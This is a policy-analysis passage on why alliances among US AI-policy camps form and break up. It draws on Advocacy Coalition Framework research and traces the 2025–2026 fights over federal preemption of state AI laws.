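Although the camps use "capture" in four senses, they all complain that the companies a rule covers got to shape it in private, so the test does not show that the word is meaningless. Three remedies address this complaint directly, and none of them determines how strict AI policy should be.

Lobbying disclosure is the easiest remedy for the camps to agree on. Federal law already makes lobbyists report whom they work for, what they spend and which bills they discuss, but they do not have to say whether they supported a bill or what changes they asked for. If they did, the safety camp could see who had asked to weaken a bill, open-source developers could see whether a lab had asked for licensing, and musicians could see who had sought an exemption. Accelerationists, who suspect that a few wealthy donors finance the calls for regulation, could ask for the same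 rules to cover advocacy groups. Each camp would have to accept some exposure, including the safety camp, which depends on funding from Coefficient Giving.

Conflict-of-interest rules would require officials to sell their stakes in companies or step back from decisions about those companies. The safety camp would apply the rules to people like Sacks, and accelerationists would apply them to officials who come from Anthropic or organisations with financial ties to it. But many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a frontier lab or own shares in one, so a two-year bar on former employees could leave a testing body with very few people able to do the tests.

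The safety camp wants evaluators to be independent of the companies they test, because a lab that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. One solution is to have every covered company pay into a common fund and a public body assign the evaluators. Open-source developers would also benefit if no evaluator took money from their closed rivals. The five forecasters who disagreed about nearly everything in AI's future all supported independent audits. But independence from the companies is not enough, since the 2026 federal review was independent of the labs and its critics still feared the government.

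Something close to this agreement appeared on 9 September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking President Trump to publish the review framework. The other signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the National Association of Voice Actors. They argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. The signatories meant the same thing by capture and agreed that publishing the framework would fix the problem.

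The letter's signatories had not agreed on what should happen after publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called in June for mandatory reviews, which free-market groups are unlikely to want. Some of those with most to gain did not sign. None of the 25 original signatories of Nvidia's letter signed this one, although it made their argument about competition. Most of the 25 are companies that may have preferred not to annoy the White House. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation had defended open weights in July but did not join the campaign to open up the review itself.

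## When coalitions hold and when they break up

Researchers who use the ACF have spent more than thirty years studying what happens to allies, like the groups behind the September 2026 letter, after they win or lose. In studies of oil drilling, car exhaust, nuclear power and fishing, they have mostly found that people who disagree about the fundamentals of a subject stay on opposite sides for a long time. They know less about why people on the same side cooperate, which matters more for four camps that share few fundamentals.

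### What the framework predicts

Weible and Nohrstedt list five hypotheses about coalitions. The best known is that when policy core beliefs are in dispute, the line-up of allies and opponents stays fairly stable for a decade or so. A dispute over what the problem is, or who should decide, should therefore keep people on the same sides for years, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect the same of groups that came together over a deadline or a reporting form.

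Members of a coalition can also be expected to agree more about the policy core than about details, and to give up details under pressure before they admit any weakness in the core. In the dispute over the dam, people who want a free-flowing river might accept a lower dam with a better fish ladder, but they would hold out much longer before accepting that farmers downstream matter more than the river. If this is right, opponents can usually bargain over details.

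The other two hypotheses compare kinds of coalition members. The ACF predicts that leaders of purposive groups, which exist for a cause, have less freedom to change position than leaders of material groups, which exist to make money. A river charity that accepted the dam would have to explain itself to people who joined to protect the river, whereas a fishing lodge could change sides if the state offered enough for its land. The ACF also predicts that government agencies will take more moderate positions than the interest groups allied with them.

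Mozilla and the Center for AI Safety should therefore be more predictable allies than Nvidia or a record label, but also harder to bargain with.

### Hearings on oil and cars

Hank Jenkins-Smith, Gilbert St. Clair and Brian Woods tested the framework in 1991 on US hearings about offshore oil. Hearings suit this kind of test because many of the same organisations come back year after year to answer similar questions.

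Schlager (1995), in *Policy making and collective action*, describes a further study by Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair (1993), on offshore leasing from 1969 to 1986. Environmental groups and oil companies stayed opposed to each other throughout on leasing, environmental regulation and the proper role of coastal states.

The federal agencies took positions between the coalitions, as the framework predicts, but those positions changed. The Department of the Interior, which leases the seabed, shifted with the oil crises of 1973–74 and 1979–80 and with Jimmy Carter's presidency. An AI camp with allies in a federal agency could likewise lose them at the next election or emergency. Sabatier and Weible cite the same dispute as evidence that self-interest sways material groups more than purposive ones. Weible and Nohrstedt list both offshore studies among tests with mixed results, which found defections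 as well as stability.

Zafonte and Sabatier (2004), in *Short-Term Versus Long-Term Coalitions in the Policy Process*, tried to explain why some scholars had found coalitions that lasted for decades while others had found only brief ones. They suspected that few scholars had followed one dispute systematically for long enough, and that most had failed to separate disputes over fundamentals from disputes over secondary interests. So they coded organisations' testimony on car pollution from 1963 to 1989. The line-up of interest groups, legislators, local governments and agencies stayed fairly stable, even though the oil embargo of 1973–74 made fuel suddenly scarce and the 1980 elections brought in Ronald Reagan, who wanted less regulation.

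Some groups did change sides, and a single group's move can matter a great deal in a dispute like this. The United Auto Workers, for example, supported strict exhaust limits in 1970. In 1977, after the mid-1970s recession had cost many of its members their jobs, the union lobbied alongside the carmakers to postpone the limits.

A particular alliance can break up even when the overall line-up is stable. Suppose each organisation independently has a 97 per cent chance of staying on the same side from one year to the next. After ten years, about 74 per cent will never have moved, which most people would call stable. But the chance that all five members of a given alliance have stayed is only about 22 per cent. Real groups watch one another, so they probably stay or leave together more often than independent choices would imply. Still, the odds of keeping every member of an alliance are likely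 to be worse than studies of whole line-ups suggest.

Zafonte and Sabatier also found little support for the idea that broad beliefs are more stable than narrow ones. This conflicts with the ACF's prediction that its three layers of belief differ in how easily they change. One possible explanation is that people had turned some details into matters of principle. In 1970 Congress required a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by the mid-1970s, and the two sides then fought for years over the number and the dates. Accepting a smaller cut would have looked like abandoning the goal of clean air.

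Something similar may have happened with AI and copyright. Requiring permission before training is, in theory, only one way to get creators paid, but the Human Artistry Campaign is unlikely to trade it away. Anyone planning a bargain between the camps needs to know which of their secondary demands have become this hard to trade away.

Collantes (2005), in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, studied a narrower dispute and found that groups of witnesses with similar views showed some stability, but less than earlier studies had found. In 1990 California's air regulator ordered the big carmakers to make sure that 2 per cent of the new cars they sold in the state from 1998 produced no exhaust pollution, rising to 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003. It reviewed the rule every two years, and carmakers, oil companies and environmental groups argued about it each time. Collantes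 identified the groups by coding testimony from the hearings of 1990, 1996, 2001 and 2003 and working out which policy core beliefs tended to go together.

The changing technology may be part of the reason. In 1990 people argued about whether carmakers could sell battery cars at all, and by 2003 they were also arguing about how much credit to give hybrids and hydrogen fuel cells. A carmaker that was behind on batteries might be ahead on hybrids. AI policy resembles this dispute more than the one over offshore drilling, because the models change between one hearing and the next.

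Collantes also built a mathematical model of the regulator and the rival carmakers and concluded that competition among the companies tends to prevent them from colluding. The AI labs' split over SB 1047 fits this reasonably well.

These studies of testimony may all overstate how well coalitions hold, because a group that loses interest and stops attending hearings drops out of the record without appearing to defect.

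### Swedish reactors and Californian fish

Unlike oil companies and environmental groups, political parties have to win elections, and Swedish nuclear policy shows how this affects their alliances. *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase Out*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, traces the dispute to 1973, when the Centre Party declared that it would work to eliminate nuclear power. In 1976 the party formed a government with the Liberals and the conservative Moderates, who did not share that aim. Their shared wish to end more than four decades of Social Democratic dominance was enough to bring the three together, but they could not agree about reactors, and the Centre Party left the government in 1978.

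In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Sweden's Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power, agreed within days to hold a referendum. The Centre Party and its two former partners no longer had to settle the question themselves, and they formed another government that autumn. It lasted until 1981, when the Moderates left over taxes. Postponing the issue that divided the three parties had brought them back together, but it had not given them a shared policy core.

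The 1980 referendum was advisory, and its ballot offered only different versions of a phase-out. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, but in 2010 it voted narrowly to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Some parties had accepted the language of a phase-out without coming to believe in it.

Nohrstedt used the referendum to test whether policy changes after a shock because politicians learn from the event or because they act to protect their political interests. He found that some had traded away policy core beliefs, which supports the second explanation. In *Do Advocacy Coalitions Matter?* (2010), he examined Swedish nuclear policy through the 1970s and 1980s, including the response to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The coalitions were stable, and interests and political learning (roughly, learning about strategy) were important in explaining what changed. So policy can change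 while the people who argue about it keep their positions, and a camp that wins a law after an AI disaster may not have won over the politicians who voted for it.

California's commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine reserves despite disagreeing about causes, presumably because the reserves threatened both groups. But California law also provides for "state marine parks", which ban commercial fishing and can allow recreational fishing. An official who wanted to divide the opposition could offer recreational fishers a park instead.

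The creator-rights camp is vulnerable to the same tactic. If Congress offered the NO FAKES Act in exchange for preemption, actors and singers might accept while novelists refused, and their shared opposition to training without permission would not settle the disagreement.

### Schlager's objection

Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair identified coalitions by what their members said. Schlager objected that this shows only that people agree. In the offshore study, oil shocks and presidents explained why the Department of the Interior changed its position, and the coalitions did not appear to do anything. She thought the ACF explained well what people believe and how they learn, but not why people who want the same thing would spend time and money pursuing it together.

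Suppose ten museums would each gain $50,000 a year from a tax change, and campaigning for it would cost $100,000. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10,000 and gains five times that in the first year. But a museum that pays nothing also gets the tax change, so every director has a reason to let the other nine pay.

Even if all ten are willing to pay, they have to agree on which tax change to ask for. One version might favour museums with large endowments, and another small ones in rented buildings. They then have to settle how closely to work together. Agreeing on what to tell legislators costs little. A permanent association that does research and checks whether members have kept their promises costs much more, and Schlager expected groups to pay for one only if they could keep most of the benefits.

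To explain when alliances form and last, Schlager drew largely on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources without a government to force them. Schlager predicted that people who share beliefs are more likely to start cooperating if they meet repeatedly, can easily find out about each other, and think the policy will treat each of them fairly. She expected an alliance to be more likely to last if the people who benefit most from its work belong to it, if members' gains are in line with what they contribute, and if members check up on one another.

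Coalition members can be treated fairly without being treated equally, because they contribute different things. Schlager notes, for example, that the Speaker of the House is worth more to an alliance than a junior representative with the same beliefs. Differences can also make cooperation harder, because a legislator, a journalist and a lobbyist have to satisfy different people. She also cites an experiment by John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes, in which people could each contribute to a common good or keep what they had. Groups in which everybody promised to cooperate contributed substantially more than groups in which only some people promised. Lobbyists work in very different conditions from strangers in a laboratory, but the result suggests that one member's conspicuous refusal to sign could weaken the others' cooperation, and that this could matter more than the loss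 of one signature.

Sabatier and Weible replied that people with the same beliefs find it easier to cooperate because they trust one another and are willing to share costs. They also pointed to the devil shift and to how little effort weak coordination takes. In 2007 they admitted that no empirical study had examined these reasons, although there was some evidence that the ACF's view of people was at least as good as Ostrom's. When William Leach and Sabatier used both views to predict the success of partnerships that manage river basins, the ACF's did slightly better.

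The replies are reasonable for a coalition that shares a policy core, but they are less reassuring for an alliance of convenience. Its members can't count on the trust that comes from shared beliefs, so the alliance depends on fear of a common opponent and on how easy it is to sign a letter. That fear fades once the opponent loses. Easy cooperation can continue, but members also lose little by ending it.

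### Trust, brokers and money

Much of the research since Schlager's article has looked for what else brings people together. Wesche and colleagues found 35 empirical studies of coordination published by June 2020, covering 16 policy subjects in seven countries.

Potential allies first have to know about one another. The 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara led coastal residents and environmental groups, who had rarely dealt with each other, to act together against offshore drilling. In the Netherlands, fishermen joined environmentalists against a coastal protection scheme that threatened fish. Governments can also create the contact. American legislators set up partnerships on marine aquaculture that brought together companies, officials and others, and Calanni and colleagues found that members worked together despite different beliefs because they all wanted the industry to develop.

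Whether shared beliefs explain who coordinates seems to depend on how fierce the conflict is. Aquaculture was a fairly calm subject. In the much angrier disputes over fracking in New York, Colorado and Texas, shared beliefs did help explain who coordinated, though only moderately. Wesche and colleagues point out that nobody has defined where a calm subsystem ends and a contested one begins, so the pattern is hard to use as a rule.

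Trust matters, but researchers disagree about whether it comes before cooperation or grows out of it. Henry found that in regional land-use and transport planning in California, shared beliefs made no significant difference to who coordinated. In related work, he and his colleagues found that people came together through brokers whom different sides trusted. Nicholas Carlini played a similar role when he brought together the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams. But relying on a broker means relying on one person, who may change jobs, and Wesche and colleagues found little research on how or why people take on the role.

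All but one of the studies that looked at access to money, expertise or powerful people found that it helped explain who worked with whom, though it usually mattered less than other factors, including beliefs. A shortage of money can also weaken a coalition, because an organisation that has to choose between its own survival and its allies will tend to put its survival first. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, for example, several groups could leave an alliance at once without having changed their views.

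### Core members, peripheral members and young subsystems

ACF researchers separate a coalition's principal members from its peripheral, or auxiliary, members according to how central the issue is to their beliefs and what resources they have. In a 2006 study of Danish pharmacy policy, Larsen and colleagues found that principal members were more likely to stay loyal, while peripheral members might join another coalition if it gave them more influence. One explanation is that principal members share policy core beliefs, while peripheral members share mainly secondary beliefs with them.

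Alliances between AI camps have too few core members, meaning members with a lot at stake in the shared cause. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a bill about mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, which have little to do with actors' contracts. A safety group that supported a bill on voice cloning would also be working outside its main concern. Each can sincerely support the other's cause and still leave the alliance first, because it would lose less if the bill failed. The most dependable partners are probably people who belong to both camps, such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt, but there are few of them.

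The age of the subsystem also matters. Wesche and colleagues, using a definition from Michael Jones and Jenkins-Smith, call a subsystem nascent once it has a community of people who see themselves as specialists, government units that deal with the subject, and interest groups that treat it as a major concern. It becomes mature when participants have been trying to influence policy for about seven to ten years.

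AI policy now has all three features of a nascent subsystem. Most of the safety camp's campaigning in Washington dates from 2023, so the subsystem would mature sometime between 2030 and 2033. The creator-rights camp has known its allies and enemies in copyright policy much longer than it has known the safety camp. If its copyright allies and the safety camp wanted different things, the copyright allies would have the advantage.

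People in a young subsystem have less settled beliefs, so they find it harder to recognise who agrees with them. They rely more on trust and earlier contacts than on shared beliefs, coordinate weakly, and may form several coalitions where an observer expected one. Nohrstedt and Olofsson, in *Advocacy Coalition Politics and Strategies on Hydraulic Fracturing in Sweden*, describe how fracking went from a non-issue in 2011 to a public controversy involving hundreds of organisations and individuals three years later. Most of those they studied opposed expanding fracking, but they found only scattered clusters of people working together and concluded that there was no single coalition against it.

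Research suggests that people tend to divide by belief on contested subjects but remain mixed on new ones. AI policy is both new and bitterly contested, and a reasonable guess is that the mixing is temporary. Sabatier and Anne Brasher found that vague agreement around Lake Tahoe gave way to distinct coalitions between 1964 and 1985. If the same happens in AI policy, alliances that now look surprising will become rarer as the camps discover what they disagree about. The alliances most likely to survive will be those whose members already share some core policy beliefs.

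### Do mixed alliances win more often?

Some researchers who study lobbying are more optimistic about unlikely allies. Robin Phinney argued in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book about American social policy, that groups gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves. A legislator who hears the same request from a business lobby and a welfare charity learns that it has broad support, and perhaps that the two have already settled a dispute she would otherwise have had to deal with.

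Wiebke Marie Junk tested the idea in *When Diversity Works* (2019) by studying lobbying on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Mixed alliances had an advantage on issues that attracted a lot of public attention, but not on obscure ones, where politicians had less reason to care how broad the support was. Maraam Dwidar found that US agencies were more receptive to joint comments on proposed federal rules when the groups behind them were of different kinds. These findings may partly reflect which alliances form, since it is easier to recruit unlikely partners for a proposal that already has a good chance of success.

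The two bodies of work are compatible because lobbying researchers ask whether an alliance gets what it wants on one decision, while ACF researchers ask whether its members are still on the same side ten years later. An alliance can win and then fall apart. Zafonte and Sabatier's distinction between fundamental and secondary interests helps explain why, since people with different policy cores can agree on a secondary matter for long enough to win it.

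The United States Climate Action Partnership came close to doing this on a large scale. Ten companies, including BP America, Duke Energy and General Electric, founded it in 2007 with four environmental organisations to campaign for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed blueprint, and in June the House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 219 votes to 212. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, though some of its members had joined the partnership.

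The Senate never voted on the bill. In February 2010 BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership. ConocoPhillips complained that the proposals in Congress penalised American refineries and neglected natural gas, while electricity companies that burned coal had done better. This seems to fit the problem Schlager described. The companies had agreed on the principle of a limit on emissions, but once legislators started dividing up the costs, some members thought others had received a better deal.

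For the AI camps, this suggests that a mixed alliance is a good way to win a specific decision that the public is watching, such as the publication of a secret framework. It is much less reliable for anything that needs defending every year, unless the members share more of the policy core than the four camps do now.

### Signs of a break-up

The table lists questions to ask about a particular alliance, based on these findings. Nobody has tested the findings together, and most come from disputes that were older and more settled than AI. A single sign is weak evidence. The Californian fishers, for example, disagreed about causes and still opposed the reserves together. The signs that involve a common opponent or a concession to some members deserve the most attention in AI policy, because alliances between camps there rely heavily on opposition to particular bills.

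| Sign | What to ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The common opponent loses or gives up | Do the members have any joint work planned that doesn't involve this opponent? | Ingold and colleagues, on coalitions of convenience |
| Members blame different causes for the problem | Could an opponent satisfy some members and leave out the rest? | Sabatier and Weible, on California's fishers |
| Some members pay and others benefit | Who provides the money and staff, and who has failed to do promised work? | Schlager, on why alliances last |
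| The issue is a sideline for an important member | What would that member lose if the alliance failed, and who else is courting it? | Larsen and colleagues, on Danish pharmacies |
| A member's income is at risk | Has it lost a major funder, or have its own members started losing jobs? | Wesche and colleagues, on organisations' own welfare |
| A question the allies postponed is coming up for decision | Have they discussed it since they put it off? | NTI, on Sweden's parties |
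| An election is close | Would keeping the agreement cost a party votes or divide it? | Nohrstedt, on the Swedish referendum |
| The technology has changed the question | Did the members agree about the present systems or about earlier ones? | Collantes, on zero-emission cars |
| A detail has become a matter of principle | Which demand has a member defended for so long that dropping it would look like surrender? | Zafonte and Sabatier, on car pollution |
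| A friendly agency has new leaders or faces a crisis | Would the alliance still have enough support if the agency changed its position? | Jenkins-Smith and St. Clair, on offshore oil |

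## The alliance against federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

Between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026, members of Congress, often with White House support, tried five times to pass a law overriding state AI laws. None of these attempts had succeeded by early December 2026. The alliance that opposed them is probably the broadest that AI policy has produced. It included most of the safety camp, part of the creator-rights camp, and many people outside the four camps, including child-safety campaigners, trade unions, state officials of both parties and conservative populists. Accelerationists mostly wanted preemption. The terms changed each time and favoured different members of the alliance, so the groups repeatedly had to decide whether to stay together.

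### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. Senators can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions concern federal money, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause to make the moratorium a condition of broadband grants. Cruz said this affected a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole endangered all $42 billion of the existing programme, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

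The committee's list of supporters is titled *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Andreessen Horowitz popularized the term "Little Tech" for start-ups. The supporters argued that small companies could not follow dozens of conflicting state rules and that the burden would help China.

The opponents all had an interest in protecting state law. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws at risk, ranging from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles (Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025)). The safety camp wanted to protect bills on the largest developers then moving through the legislatures of New York and California. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which lets people sue over imitations of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican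 governors objected because the preemption clause took power from them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson led the resistance among Republican senators.

Cruz then offered some opponents a separate deal. He and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI systems too heavily. Creators and child-safety groups would have kept much of what they wanted, but the safety camp would have got nothing. Critics said the burden condition would cancel out the exemptions, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later. She joined Democrats on an amendment to delete the whole clause, as Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The Senate adopted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

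That margin makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to delete the clause after his compromise collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Blackburn, the creators' ally in the Senate, had been ready to settle without the safety camp, and changed her mind because the exemptions looked unreliable. If she had kept to the deal for one more day, the vote might have been close.

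### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Nobody published a text. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Chris MacKenzie complained that neither chamber's version of the bill had contained preemption. Supporters included President Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2025). A trade association for technology companies estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, though the association's membership is a reason for some suspicion of that figure.

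Leading the Future, the accelerationists' campaign fund, announced a three-week, $10 million push. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht described the opposition as running from Steve Bannon to Joseph Gordon-Levitt. A draft executive order against state AI laws also leaked. Leicht thought the White House meant it to put pressure on Congress, since Republican legislators had little reason to act while the existing state laws suited them. Opponents therefore had to campaign against both the order and the defence bill clause, and on 26 November a group of House members wrote to congressional leaders opposing both (Matsui, 2025).

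On 2 December, Scalise gave up on adding the measure to the defence bill, telling reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). ARI credited the defeat to state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers (Belanger's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, 2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* gave a simpler explanation for both defeats, that the sponsors had infuriated people across the political spectrum by offering preemption without a meaningful federal standard.

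Trump signed the order on 11 December. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed federal agencies to help (UBS). A president cannot repeal a state's law, so those laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The order also directed officials to draft a federal framework for Congress, which should leave state child-safety laws alone. This was the second exemption offered to child-safety groups in six months, while the safety camp had been offered none.

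The open-source camp split between its commercial and civic wings. On the commercial side, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were among the main donors to Leading the Future, and Meta set up its own fund for state elections. The civic wing was much less visible on either side, and it had reasons to dislike both outcomes. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI had all objected to California's SB 1047, and fifty such laws would be worse for volunteer developers than one. But Mozilla also wants enforceable rules against monopoly and abuse, and a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them would have removed the only ones on offer. Groups in that position tend to stay out of the campaign, and neither side could count on the civic wing's support.

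### Two offers in one week

In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asked Congress to replace state AI rules with national ones by the end of the year (Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*). Two days earlier, Senator Blackburn had released a draft bill that would have amended the Copyright Act in creators' favour on AI training. The White House wanted to leave that question to the courts (Proskauer).

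SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed the White House version, according to the news aggregator Particle News (*SAG-AFTRA backs Trump's national AI framework, presses Congress on deepfake protections*). The union accepted that judges should settle the training dispute and asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. This was the clearest departure from the alliance by a member of one of the four camps. Actors mostly sell performances, so a bill against digital replicas gives them more than a copyright rule would, while the reverse is true for novelists.

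The safety camp received its first serious offer on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's small body for testing AI models, a firm legal basis. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's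 *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

That wording was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It threatened laws like California's SB 53, but on its face it did not cover laws on how people use AI, such as deepfake bans. Under the draft, the safety camp would have given up state laws it cared about in exchange for federal ones on the same subject. Unions, consumer groups and creators would have gotten very little of what they had asked for.

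The groups in the alliance all rejected the bipartisan draft despite its safety provisions. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and unions and consumer advocates also attacked it. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht described the advertisements as emphasizing preemption without mentioning the draft's safety provisions.

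Four days after the draft appeared, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Blackburn was leading talks on a package that would preempt some state AI laws, reportedly for three years. In return, the White House was offering the alliance's other half its support for age verification rules, the NO FAKES Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms caused by features such as endless scrolling. Blackburn, who had sunk the 2025 moratorium, was now the main sponsor of preemption, though her office said the package would not be a blanket ban.

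To win support, the White House met with conservative family and anti-exploitation groups, including the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and separately with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI (Zweifel-Keegan, *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*). None of the groups named in that account belongs to the safety camp. Blackburn was also seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee, where a law protecting musicians would have been popular.

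Creators had less reason than anyone else to resist preemption, because the NO FAKES Act already contained some. In its 2025 endorsement, the Human Artistry Campaign praised the bill for preserving existing state rights such as those in the ELVIS Act, but the bill would stop states from making new laws on digital replicas (Sen. Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*). The campaign welcomed the bill's progress again in June (Complete Music Update, 2026), when the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it. The bill's supporters by then included OpenAI, YouTube and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions (*NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee*), so creators might reasonably have hoped to pass it without conceding preemption in return. The campaign's statements show that it supported the bill, but not whether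 it would have accepted that trade.

The talks were in trouble by 24 June. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, that White House officials disagreed about how broad the override should be, and that the House had dropped the duty to protect children from harmful design. Some groups that would normally support preemption also objected. The James Madison Institute said that preemption on these terms would be a Pyrrhic victory because Americans would lose their freedom to speak online in exchange.

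The best evidence in the alliance's favour is that child-safety groups hesitated when the White House finally offered to help with the Kids Online Safety Act, which Congress had been considering since 2022. But they may have hesitated for reasons other than loyalty to the safety camp. They had state laws of their own to protect, and they could see that the House wanted to pass a weaker bill under the same name. Congress never voted on the package, so nobody had to choose in public.

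### Blocking and building

Groups can oppose a bill for different reasons, but to pass one, its supporters have to agree on what it contains. Suppose a bill has five clauses, and six groups each have an 80 per cent chance of finding any given clause acceptable. The chance that a given group objects to at least one clause is about 67 per cent, so opponents are easy to recruit. The chance that all six groups accept all five clauses is about 1 in 800. Real groups do accept clauses they dislike, but usually in exchange for something they want, which requires them to trust each other or to share some idea of what matters most.

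The rules of Congress also make it easier to block a bill than to pass one. Outside the budget process, a bill generally needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so its opponents need to win at only one of those stages. The 2025 moratorium was also unusually easy to oppose because it threatened the laws that each member of the alliance valued most. Once the sponsors began drafting narrower versions, each version threatened some members of the alliance and spared others.

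In *The Flood*, written a month after the Obernolte-Trahan draft, Leicht argued that the safety camp had trapped itself. To beat the moratorium, it had joined an alliance so broad that most members would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow protections against frontier AI risks. Child-safety groups and unions have no reason to give up state laws on their subjects so that federal officials can audit Anthropic. They would see a safety group that accepted such a deal as a traitor, so safety groups had to oppose even a bill containing much of what they had asked for. Leicht also worried that politicians who care about frontier safety but disagree with unions or privacy campaigners on other things might decide, after watching Trahan, to say nothing.

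Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. In an essay the previous autumn, he had proposed a similar exchange, on the condition that any safety rules went further than SB 53. He suggested that groups with few commitments to the alliance should start the talks in private, while others voiced mild reservations and quietly stopped fighting. Secret talks about a bill this size would probably leak, and allies who found out would have good reason to distrust the safety camp.

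The opposing argument is that waiting gets better terms. ARI and its allies expected voters to care more about AI each year, states to keep passing laws, and the 2026 elections to help. The state laws also gave them something to fall back on. For example, on an invented scale, a safety group might value keeping the state laws at 3, the June draft at 5 and the federal law it wants at 10. If it refuses the draft, it keeps at least the 3, so refusing is worthwhile if the chance of eventually winning the law it wants is above about 29 per cent. Without the state laws, the chance would have to be above half.

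These numbers don't account for timing. A safeguard that arrives in 2026 is worth more than the same safeguard in 2028 if the danger grows quickly, and much of the safety camp believes it will. Leicht added that rising public interest helps to stop accelerationists but does not necessarily help frontier safety, because voters are more worried about jobs and children. The record of offers, at least up to September 2026, supports the case for waiting.

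| Attempt | State laws overridden | Offered in return | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, mid-2025 | Most AI laws for ten years, then five | Nothing at first, then exemptions for child-safety and likeness laws | Creators and child-safety groups, under the exemptions |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | No published terms | Nothing known | Nobody in the alliance |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits and safety duties | AI safety camp |
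| White House package, June 2026 | Some AI laws, reportedly for three years | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, age checks | Creators and child-safety groups |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Duty of care, power to block models | AI safety camp |

### The Senate draft and the September letter

In July, Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were close to announcing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a newswire summary of a Punchbowl report. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop them through injunctions. The department had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market a few weeks earlier,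 which may explain the objection. Anthropic, the company closest to the safety camp, was therefore asking for less government power than many in that camp wanted.

By September the senators were discussing stronger terms than any earlier bill had offered. Stan, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), summarised a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

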